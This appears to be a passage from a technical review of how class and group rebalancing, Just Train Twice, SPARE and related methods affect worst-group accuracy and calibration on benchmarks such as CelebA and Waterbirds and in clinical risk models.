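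The ratio was at least 1 for every class in every run, with one exception on CelebA. For example, the features of blond men are generally more spread out than those of blond women, which could make new blond men harder to classify. In all six runs on CelebA and CivilComments, the class with the highest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. This was true in only three of six runs on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, so the ratio is at best a partial explanation.

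### Group balancing can collapse too

In an appendix, Hill and colleagues report that oversampling and upweighting by group also caused worst-group accuracy to fall sharply during training, even though group balancing removes the link between label and attribute. Their experiments used ResNet-50 and BERT on CelebA and CivilComments, and group subsampling did not cause the same drop.

In the 20-epoch CelebA runs, group oversampling draws each image of a blond man nearly 600 times, so overfitting is a more plausible cause of the decline here than it was for class balancing. The fading of the weights would also produce it.

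On MultiNLI, upweighting by group collapsed but oversampling did not, even though the two have the same expected loss. Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting gives too much weight to noisy examples. Its occasional large updates may also contribute. Only about one in five batches of 32 examples contains an entailment with negation, and upweighting then counts that example about 23 times.

### What early stopping requires

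Early stopping explains most of the disagreement with the earlier, favourable results. The best group-oversampling setting that Idrissi and colleagues found on CelebA trained for less than a third as long as these runs. LaBonte and colleagues agree that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse.

An engineer has to measure accuracy on the rare pairing regularly during training and save the network from the point where that accuracy is highest. This takes enough validation examples to distinguish a real decline from noise. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 3 points. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points, but its designers enlarged the rare groups. With the same proportions as the training set, its 1,199 photographs would include only 14 waterbirds on land. The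 standard error would then be nearly 11 points, and a drop from 80% to 70% would be impossible to tell from chance.

Without attribute labels, worst-class accuracy can partly substitute for worst-group accuracy. Blond men make up 6% of the blond validation faces in CelebA, so a 40-point fall in accuracy on them lowers accuracy on the whole class by only 2.4 points. With 3,056 blond faces, that drop is still several times the standard error. LaBonte and colleagues used worst-class accuracy to choose the balancing method and mixture ratio, and it led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. They did not test it as a stopping rule.

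### Which examples the rare group contains

Besides group sizes and training length, the content of the examples can affect accuracy. In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) trained networks on several subsets of Waterbirds, each with 10% of the photographs. Four of the subsets had identical group counts, with 18.8% of birds on the wrong background. The table shows worst-group accuracy and the share of birds that the network classified correctly on all four replacement backgrounds, in percent.

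| Subset | Birds on the wrong background | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Fixed group counts, difficult photographs | 18.8 | 52.2 | 73.7 |
| Fixed group counts, random photographs | 18.8 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Fixed group counts, easy photographs | 18.8 | 64.0 | 85.8 |
| Their own selection method | 18.8 | 68.6 | 86.5 |

Including more photographs of birds on the wrong background raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points when the photographs were chosen at random, but did not raise it when they were difficult. Choosing easy photographs worked hardly better than choosing at random, so avoiding the hardest examples matters more than finding the easiest.

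Dharmasiri and colleagues had found much the same in 2025 on Waterbirds and on a set of car photographs. They scored an example's difficulty by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities $p$ and the correct answer $y$, $\lVert p-y\rVert_2$. With two classes, the score is 0.14 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 1.34 when the probability is 5%. Training on small group-balanced subsets of the highest-scoring examples gave worst-group accuracy no better than training on random balanced subsets, and often worse.

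Bad examples are one likely reason. High scores often go to images that have the wrong label or are too unusual to teach the network much, and Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels. When Dharmasiri and colleagues selected difficult examples without balancing the groups, leaving out the hardest 3% improved worst-group accuracy at the smallest subset sizes. Three wrong labels make up 5% of a group of 56, and oversampling repeats them as often as the good examples. None of these studies tested whether removing such examples first makes oversampling safer, though the experiment would take few resources.

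Rarity is no better as the only criterion. Zhang and colleagues' method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's features down into many concepts, such as "feeder" or "hand", of which only a few are active in any one image. If $x_i[c]$ is the strength of concept $c$ in image $i$, the basic score for a subset $S$ is

$$F(S)=\sum_c\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\in S}x_i[c]\Big).$$

Because of the logarithm, each additional image with a given concept adds less to the score. The first image with a concept at strength 1 adds 0.69, and the tenth adds about 0.10. The method also gives an image credit for concepts that similar images share, which puts isolated, unusual images at a disadvantage. On NABirds, a bird species dataset, a 10% subset chosen this way gave 42.9% accuracy. Without the credit for similar images, accuracy fell to 37.9%. Choosing images purely for their rare concepts gave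 33.1%, less than the 35.6% for a random subset.

The full method also kept 60 bird images that included human hands, from 50 species, while random selection kept 20 from 20 species. Accuracy on test images with prominent hands rose from 28.6% to 51.4%. The hand images were all different, so this gain came from wider coverage, not repetition.

### Hard examples in the common groups

Difficult examples in the common groups can also do harm, by teaching the network the shortcut. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through 100 training images from one class of CIFAR-10, or 0.2% of the training set, and then added the line to test images of another class. The line caused almost no mistakes when the 100 training images were the easiest in their class, but when they were the hardest, the network misclassified nearly all the marked test images.

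The networks trained on easy images also relied on the line early in training, but later stopped. The line does little to reduce the loss when a network can recognise the object, but it may be the quickest way to reduce the loss on a hard image.

Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern on CelebA, with gender as the label and glasses as the shortcut. In their training set, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing the easiest 97% did not. Oversampling could not have helped here, because there were no women with glasses to repeat.

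How to find the harmful examples depends on how strong the shortcut is. A weak shortcut, such as the glasses, hardly affects how difficult an image is, so an engineer can remove the hardest images in each class without knowing who wears glasses. With a strong shortcut, the hardest images are mostly the rare pairings, so this approach would delete them. Fazla and Hashemi show that on Waterbirds, where the background is a strong shortcut, removing it from a photograph changes the difficulty score considerably.

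For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and remove the hardest examples only from the common groups. Compared with ordinary training, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. An earlier paper, *Better than Balancing*, also reports that removing the examples responsible for a shortcut can correct a classifier. But Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DRoP*, found that existing pruning methods, which aim to save computation, can produce highly biased classifiers.

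Selecting difficult examples from a whole dataset also has inconsistent effects. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained networks on 40% of Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracies of 74.6% with difficult photographs, 58.2% with random ones and 30.2% with easy ones. Difficult photographs gave the highest accuracy because they include more of the exceptions. On CelebA the order was reversed, with 38.3% for difficult photographs, 58.9% for random ones and 79.0% for easy ones. The network trained on easy faces may just have labelled more people blond, since its average accuracy was about five points lower than that of the network trained on random ones.

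### Conditions and expected effects

The table below combines these results with the earlier comparisons. "Oversampling" includes upweighting and applies to both classes and groups unless an entry specifies one. The entries about the number of rare examples are the least certain, because no study varied that number while keeping everything else fixed.

| Condition | Oversampling | Class subsampling | Group subsampling |
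|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops at the best validation result | Raises accuracy, by group about as much as group subsampling | Little gain, and losses on some datasets | Raises accuracy |
| Training continues until the network fits all its data | Can lose all its gains, as on CelebA and CivilComments | Depends on where the rare group sits | Keeps most of its gains |
| Tens of distinct rare examples | Can work in short runs; repeats any wrong labels many times | Harmful if it deletes any of them | Can work, but discards nearly all the data |
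| Thousands of distinct rare examples | Less repetition, but can still collapse in long runs | Depends on where the rare group sits | Works, and keeps more data |
| Small group only in the rare class (blond men) | Helps early, then may collapse | Keeps every rare example and helps in long runs | Helps |
| Small group in the common class (landbirds on water) | Keeps every rare example | Deletes rare examples and lowers accuracy | Helps |
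| Strong shortcut (Waterbirds) | By group, counters the shortcut; by class, leaves it in place | Leaves the shortcut in place | Counters the shortcut |
| Weak shortcut and a rare label (CivilComments) | By class, gives much of the available gain if training stops in time | Discards much useful data; a 3:1 mixture works better | Helps |
| Weak shortcut and balanced labels (MultiNLI) | By class, no effect; by group, a small gain at best | Almost no effect | Small gain at best; discards 96% of the data |
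| No examples of the pairing | Cannot add any | Cannot add any | Impossible |

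## Must the rare pairings be labelled in advance?

Balancing groups requires knowing which attribute misleads the model and recording its value for every training example. Datasets come with class labels, but rarely with labels for the background of a photograph or the hospital that produced an X-ray. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) add in *Spread Spurious Attribute* that such labels probably cost more to collect, because the annotator has to understand both the class label and the attribute.

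Several methods, including automatic feature reweighting, try to identify the rare pairings from how a network learns. They do well on the standard datasets, but most still use some attribute labels to choose their settings.

### Just Train Twice

The best-known method is the one that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed in *Just Train Twice* (2021):

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited time. The best settings were 60 epochs on Waterbirds, one on CelebA and two on each text dataset.
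2. Collect all the training examples that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Repeat each example in the error set many times (100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA, 6 on the text datasets) and keep one copy of everything else.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged dataset.

The premise is that networks learn a strong shortcut early, so their early mistakes should mostly be examples that contradict it. If the first stage runs too long, the network fits those examples too, and the error set is no longer useful for finding them. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first stage ran for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

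An earlier method, Learning from Failure (2020), trained two networks side by side and kept updating the example weights. Liu and colleagues found that a fixed error set works better. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they recomputed the set every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average over four datasets, closing about 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. Much of this gain depended on a weak baseline. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training carefully, Just Train Twice beat it by only 0.6 points on average.

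### What the mistakes contain

The error sets are far from a clean list of rare pairings. The next table shows their approximate composition, reconstructed from the rates that Liu and colleagues report.

| Group | Training examples | In the error set | Copies in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 7,000 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |
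| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3 | 3,800 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,310 | 66,000 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 10,600 | 545,000 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 1,800 | 157,000 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 60 | 75,000 |

On Waterbirds, more than half of the mistakes are waterbirds on water, a common pairing, and the first network classifies most of the landbirds on water correctly. Even so, repeating the mistakes nearly removes the shortcut. Water backgrounds then appear behind 75% of waterbirds and 65% of landbirds, compared with 95% and 5% before.

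On CelebA, the repetition does not remove the shortcut. The odds of being a woman are about 15 times as high for blond people as for everyone else in the original data, and about 17 times as high after the repetition. But the share of blond faces rises from 15% to about 72%, so the gain on blond men seems to come from making "blond" a more likely answer, as class balancing does. The fall in average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0% fits this explanation.

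Liu and colleagues' tests also suggest that rare labels matter. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 6 points when they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, but by only 0.7 points when they swapped each mistake for a random example from the same group. When they used true group labels to repeat only the examples that contradict the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, lower than with Just Train Twice. On CelebA those examples include all the non-blond women, so repeating them makes blond hair even rarer.

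Mistakes thus mark examples that are hard for any reason, not just because they are rare. *Echoes* (2023) points out that common groups are so large that, even at a low error rate, the mistakes on them can outnumber the rare examples. In CelebA, a 2% error rate on everyone except blond men would flag about 3,200 faces, more than twice the number of blond men.

Later methods try to get a cleaner error set. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) gives each training example its own adjustable term during the first stage. The network can use this term to fit hard examples, so it learns less from them and gets them wrong once the term is removed. But a cleaner set may not be essential. The detector in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged about twice as many examples as there were rare ones, yet rebalancing with it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds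 from 57.3% to 80.8%. That result comes from a single run on one dataset.

### Clustering instead of counting mistakes

SPARE, a method from Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, groups examples by the network's early outputs, whether or not they are correct. Its theory covers two-layer networks. Early in training, the core feature and the shortcut contribute to the output of an example in class $c$ in proportion to

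$$\|v_{\text{core}}\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

Here $\|v\|$ is the strength of a feature, $n_c$ is the size of the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with attribute value $s$ in that class and the other class. For landbirds on land, the two fractions are 0.77 and 0.72.

The core feature contributes equally to every example in a class, so apart from noise, only the shortcut separates them. Clustering can therefore find a waterbird on land even if the network classifies it correctly, whereas Just Train Twice can find it only if the background influences the network more than the bird does and causes a misclassification.

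SPARE trains a network for an epoch or two, clusters its outputs within each class, and then samples each example with probability proportional to $(1/\text{cluster size})^{\lambda}$. With clusters of 900 and 100, $\lambda=1$ gives each cluster half of the draws and $\lambda=2$ gives the small one 90%. The method sets $\lambda$ according to how well the clusters separate.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) clusters the features of a fully trained network. It averages the features of each class and flags examples that lie closer to another class's average. For each class, the midpoint between the averages of the flagged and unflagged examples estimates what the class average would be without the shortcut. The method then learns to rescale the features so that examples move towards this midpoint, and fits a new last layer on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged examples.

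In the paper's simplified model, flagging works if

$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label and $B$ is the shortcut's strength relative to the core feature. At 95% agreement, the shortcut has to be at least 1.05 times as strong as the core feature, and at 75% it has to be 1.41 times as strong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for weaker shortcuts.

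The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a cow or a fireplug. The UrbanCars column and the SPARE results come from the SPARE paper.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 55.8 |
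| SPARE | validation | 91.6 | 90.3 | not tested | not tested | 76.9 |
| *Let Samples Speak* | none | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 | not tested |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 75.2 |

SPARE matches Group DRO without group labels for the training data, though on these benchmarks it uses validation labels to decide when to cluster. *Let Samples Speak* has the same four-dataset average as Group DRO (82.0%), but only because of its large lead on CivilComments. That lead may come from using a different version of the dataset, since LaBonte and colleagues did as well with class balancing alone on the version that merges the identity categories. The method also fits its correction on validation data, and the Waterbirds validation set is evenly split between backgrounds. Its most useful result is on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where it raised worst-group accuracy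 from 31.2% to 70.2% but lowered average accuracy by about eight points. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy there was 74.5%.

UrbanCars shows how a poor guess about the groups can exchange one shortcut for another. After a first stage of one epoch, Just Train Twice was 8.1 points less accurate than average on cars with an unusual background and 13.3 points less accurate on cars beside an unusual object. After two epochs, the gaps were 23.3 and 5.3 points. SPARE kept both gaps to about five points or less. (The SPARE paper is inconsistent about cars with both unusual features. One table puts them 8.9 points below average, but the 76.9% above implies a gap of nearly 20.)

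SPARE has also found a shortcut that nobody had labelled. In a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, its clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure the effect. SPARE raised accuracy on the rare frog group from 80.8% to 92.3% and slightly improved accuracy on the rare insect group. Just Train Twice matched this on the frogs but lowered accuracy on the insects from 91.7% to 75.0%. The frog percentages are all multiples of 1/26, so the test group probably had 26 photographs, which would mean that three more were classified correctly.

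### When the groups are wrong

People can also choose the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) begins with a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Resampling by sex had not helped. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as shortcuts and which were not equally common in men and women.

They recreated this situation in four datasets. In the X-ray version, the label is fluid around the lungs and the shortcut is a pacemaker. The pacemaker matches the label for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other, so a model that relies on it does worse on the latter. An engineer who sees this gap might balance the training data by sex.

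The study trained 306 models with various groupings and tested them on data without the shortcut. The table averages the results for oversampling and Group DRO over the four datasets. "Second attribute" means sex in the X-ray data and the equivalent attribute in the other datasets, such as smiling in CelebA. Accuracy is for whichever value of that attribute had the lower accuracy, and the gap is in points.

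| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Second attribute | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Random groups | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| Shortcut and label, with half the group labels corrupted | 74.1 | 5.6 |
| Shortcut, label and second attribute | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis was the best way to reduce the gap between the sexes. Depending on the grouping, the effect of oversampling and Group DRO on AUROC ranged from a gain of more than 0.07 to a loss of 0.08. Across the four correction methods tested, grouping by the second attribute lowered AUROC in 10 of 16 experiments.

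The evidence that wrong groups don't help is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. The datasets already had equal numbers of examples for each combination of label and second attribute, so balancing those combinations left the proportions unchanged. Any harm must have come from the training procedures, and Alloula and colleagues had tuned the general training settings only for ordinary training. The average drop in the table is about one point, which is less than the standard deviation between runs. Class subsampling on Waterbirds is a clearer example of harm.

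Splitting the groups more finely than necessary made little difference. An engineer who suspects that several attributes matter can therefore balance all of them together, as long as each combination has enough examples.

Wrong groups in the validation set can also mislead methods that need no group labels for training. On the X-rays, ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.740. Just Train Twice reached 0.791 when Alloula and colleagues chose its settings using validation groups defined by pacemaker and diagnosis, but only 0.695 when they defined the groups by pacemaker alone. Without validation groups, it clearly beat ordinary training only on handwritten digits.

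### Choosing a model with two rare examples

In their April 2026 study of small, skewed datasets, Delzer and Bender gave each rare group 8 images for training and 2 for validation, out of 800 and 200 in all. (One naturally skewed medical dataset had more.)

They first tried to infer the groups by clustering heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the network. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they picked out clusters by eye. Even then, they found no usable groups for four of the nine dataset versions. On CelebA, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender.

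In the most striking case, the network had to recognise smiles and the shortcut was a watermark's opacity. One inferred rare group was only 20% correct, yet Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% with the inferred labels and 4.8% with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to using two validation examples per rare group to choose models. With two examples, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time scores 100% a quarter of the time.

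More examples help, but slowly. If a model's true accuracy on a rare group is $p$, the standard error of its accuracy on $n$ examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p=0.8$, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points with 10 examples and 4.0 with 100. If a model gets 8 out of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 49% to 94% by Wilson's method, which works for small samples. If it gets 80 out of 100 right, the interval is 71% to 87%.

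If an engineer compares this model with one whose true accuracy is 70%, and tosses a coin when they tie, the engineer will pick the worse model about 31% of the time with 10 examples and about 5% of the time with 100. If the engineer compares 50 settings that all have a true accuracy of 70%, there is a 76% chance that at least one gets 10 out of 10 right. On 100 examples, the best of the 50 would typically score about 80%. These calculations assume that the models' errors are independent. Real models tend to fail on the same examples, which makes comparisons somewhat more reliable.

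Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they shrank their validation sets. With 119 Waterbirds photographs, which would include about 13 waterbirds on land, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, but with half as many, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 faces, including about 9 blond men, were enough, perhaps because they were choosing from a short list of settings.

Collecting 100 rare examples takes less work than labelling a whole dataset. Class labels are already available, so an engineer who suspects that the model relies on the background needs to check only the waterbirds. About 5% of them are on land, so checking 2,000 should yield about 100.

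A small labelled sample can also help with training. Nam and colleagues use one to train a network that predicts the attribute, then apply Group DRO to the predicted groups. To stop the predictions from favouring common groups, they adjust the confidence threshold for each group. They use labels for only 993 of 182,637 faces in CelebA and 4,123 of 288,637 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, and report results close to those of fully labelled Group DRO. But the method only works if someone already knows which attribute to label.

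### A test outside the standard datasets

Researchers developed these methods on datasets whose shortcuts they already knew, so good results there don't show that the methods would find an unknown one. A better test would hide the attribute labels from developers. An independent team would collect perhaps a dozen datasets from ordinary use and label many attributes in the test sets. Developers would receive only the inputs and class labels, and the training and validation data would have the same skew. They would commit to their rules for choosing settings before seeing results for any group.

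Some of the datasets should have weak shortcuts or several shortcuts at once. Others should have none, to show how often a method does harm when there is nothing to correct. Each rare test group would need at least 300 examples, which gives a standard error of at most 2.3 percentage points at 80% accuracy.

The comparison should include ordinary training and class balancing, both tuned by worst-class accuracy, since class balancing may explain much of what Just Train Twice achieves on CelebA. It should also include a team that spends a few days looking for shortcuts and labelling 2,000 examples. If label-free methods usually beat class balancing and rarely do worse than ordinary training, engineers could use them by default. Labelling would be a better use of their time if the labelling team wins by a wide margin.

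## Where do the errors go after rebalancing?

A classifier that correctly labels more blond men usually makes new mistakes somewhere else. On CelebA's test faces, only 180 of which show blond men, Just Train Twice made about 1,500 more errors than ordinary training. Accuracy on the standard groups doesn't measure all of the damage. Rebalancing can make a model's probabilities too high or expose a second shortcut that nobody balanced, and its gains may disappear when the model is used at another hospital.

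### Probabilities that are too high

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among faces that it scores at 70%, about 70% should be blond. Group balancing upsets this in a predictable way, because it changes how many blond and non-blond men the model trains on but not what the photographs in each group look like. For an image $x$ of a person with attribute value $s$, a perfect learner trained on balanced groups predicts

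$$\frac{P_{\text{bal}}(y=1\mid x,s)}{P_{\text{bal}}(y=0\mid x,s)}=\frac{P(y=1\mid x,s)}{P(y=0\mid x,s)}\cdot\frac{n_{0,s}}{n_{1,s}},$$

where $n_{1,s}$ and $n_{0,s}$ are the numbers of blond and non-blond training examples with that attribute value. Unlike the earlier formula for the shortcut term, this one doesn't assume that hair and sex are independent given the label.

In CelebA, the last factor is 66,874/1,387, or about 48, for men and 71,629/22,880, or about 3.1, for women. If a man's photograph implies a 5% chance of being blond, the odds are 1 to 19. Balancing multiplies those odds by 48, giving about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 72%. For a woman with the same 5% chance, the probability after balancing is 14%. The balanced classifier therefore calls all of 100 such men blond, although only about five are.

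Subtracting the logarithm of the factor undoes the change:

$$\operatorname{logit}p_{\text{corrected}}=\operatorname{logit}p_{\text{bal}}-\log\frac{n_{0,s}}{n_{1,s}} .$$

The amount to subtract from the log-odds is 3.88 for men and 1.14 for women. For the man, this lowers the log-odds from 0.93 (a probability of 72%) to −2.94, which is 5% again.

The correction also removes the gain on blond men. With the usual 50% cutoff, the corrected classifier calls a man blond only if his balanced score was above 98%, so it makes the same decisions that ordinary training would have produced. An engineer can avoid this by reporting the corrected probabilities but using the balanced ones for yes-or-no decisions.

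A 50% cutoff on the balanced score is equivalent to a cutoff of 2.0% on a man's true probability of being blond and 24% on a woman's, which are the shares of CelebA's men and women who are blond. A perfect learner would therefore make the same decisions with ordinary training and these two cutoffs as with group balancing. Using the two cutoffs requires knowing each person's sex when the model is in use, whereas the balanced classifier needs only the photograph.

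The right correction also depends on the population the model is used on. If 14.9% of men and 14.9% of women in that population are blond, the amount to subtract is 1.74 for everyone, and the same man has a 31% chance of being blond.

### Evidence from clinical risk models

Medical statisticians have studied this drawback closely, although they balanced classes rather than groups. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated 24 settings and trained logistic regressions on the original data and on data rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that, when added to a model's log-odds, makes its predictions right on average.

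Class balancing multiplies the odds by the ratio of patients without the outcome to patients with it. The intercept should therefore be minus the logarithm of that ratio, and the intercepts in the simulations were close to this value.

| Patients with the outcome | Intercept expected from the formula | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
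| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |

Without balancing, the medians were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing did not systematically improve AUROC, which measures how well the models rank patients by risk. Re-estimating the intercept on the original data corrected the miscalibration in almost every setting.

They also used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, about a fifth of them malignant. By the formula, balancing these data multiplies the estimated odds of cancer by 4.2, so a woman with a 10% risk would get an estimate of about 32%. The measured intercepts, between −1.32 and −1.50, were close to the expected −1.44. Treating every woman whose estimate from a balanced model was above 30% would have been worse than treating nobody, by a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against necessary ones.

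With a 50% cutoff, models trained without balancing identified only about 30% of the malignant tumours. Lowering the cutoff to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect as balancing. With either method, the models identified 69–75% of malignant tumours and correctly classified 74–78% of benign ones.

In *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 7,570 urology patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They found that adding synthetic patients raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.82 to as much as 0.96. They accept that the resulting model's probabilities were too high, but argue that such a model can still usefully separate high-risk from low-risk patients.

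However, the gain in AUROC may not be real. Undersampling, which adds no synthetic patients, left the random forest's AUROC at 0.83. It also raised the precision of logistic regression (the share of its alarms that are right) from 53% to 70% while AUROC stayed at 0.77. When only 10% of patients return, a balanced model with that AUROC should have a precision of about 20%, so the researchers seem to have measured precision on balanced data. If they also cross-validated on data that already contained synthetic patients, near-copies of the training patients would have appeared in the test folds. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* demonstrates this error on random data, where no model can truly beat an AUROC of 0.5, but applying SMOTE before cross-validation made models appear to do much better.

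### Whether the correction works for flexible models

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to six algorithms. When 20% or fewer of the patients had the outcome, balancing made nearly all the models overestimate risk. Balancing improved ranking for support vector machines and, to a lesser extent, random forests. Recalibration often failed to repair the probabilities fully, but it adjusted only the intercept, which could not correct predictions that were too extreme in both directions. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived a correction for models trained on balanced data. It generally improved calibration without worsening the ranking.

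In *Tipping the Balance*, the largest follow-up on real patients, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered median AUROC by at most 0.01. It worsened the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by a median of 0.029 to 0.080. The table shows some of their Brier scores, where lower is better. AutoGluon is a program that builds and combines models automatically.

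| Task and model | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.212 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 0.027 | 0.162 | 0.184 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.183 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care, random forest | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.118 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.155 |

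In the last three rows, oversampling hardly changed the Brier score, but undersampling made it much worse. Similarly, when neural networks are trained for a long time, duplicating examples loses its effect but deleting them does not. Oversampling did make AutoGluon's predictions too extreme, though, which the similar Brier scores don't show.

If a model has not absorbed the whole shift, subtracting all of it overcorrects. This may have happened in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), which applied the log-odds correction to gradient boosting trained with SMOTE. Calibration error, the average distance between predicted and observed frequencies, rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu argues that SMOTE changes what the rare examples look like as well as how many there are, which breaks the formula's assumption. But SMOTE had raised the error only slightly, from 0.082 to 0.090, so the formula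 had little to correct.

Fitting a flexible curve from scores to observed frequencies on held-out data worked much better, lowering the error to 0.026. Recalibration is also safer for a network whose training may have weakened the effect of the weights. After group balancing, it needs a separate curve for each attribute value, since one curve cannot undo a shift of 3.88 for men and 1.14 for women. The held-out set therefore needs enough blond men to fit the curve for men.

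### False alarms in the common groups

Yang and colleagues found a related tradeoff in their 2023 benchmark. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. The full benchmark compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes, using more than 10,000 trained models.

Suppose a classifier labels 40% of the blond men in CelebA's training set as blond, along with 0.5% of the other men. That makes 555 correct blond labels and 334 false alarms, a precision of 62%. A rebalanced classifier might label 85% of the blond men as blond, along with 5% of the others, which makes 1,179 correct blond labels and 3,344 false alarms. Accuracy is now at least 85% in both groups, but only 26% of the men labeled blond are blond. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect this drop in precision because it doesn't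 account for how much larger one group is than the other.

With no attribute labels available, class resampling raised the benchmark's average worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 64.3%. Two datasets, CheXpert and CelebA, account for more than nine-tenths of that gain. On four of the twelve datasets, resampling scored one to four points below ordinary training. Learning from Failure, which trains two networks side by side, averaged only 52.9%.

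*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) found similarly uneven results with newer datasets. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 80.6%. On the harder version of Spawrious, an image dataset in which location is the shortcut, it lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 26.6%, although runs varied by several points.

Yang and colleagues also tested rules for deciding when to stop training if the validation set has no attribute labels. The table shows each rule's average drop in worst-group accuracy across six datasets, compared with stopping when worst-group accuracy on the test set was highest.

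| Stop when this is highest on validation data | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 |
| AUROC | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is therefore a good substitute for group labels, although it lost 5.0 points on CelebA. However, like the measure it replaces, it doesn't count false alarms in proportion to their number. An engineer who cares about false alarms could set a minimum precision, then choose the model with the best worst-class accuracy among those that reach it.

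### A second shortcut

Photographs often contain more than one shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested image models on UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, and on several versions of ImageNet. Adding a watermark to the ImageNet images cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others across many kinds of network and training method. Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, aims to reduce reliance on several shortcuts at once.

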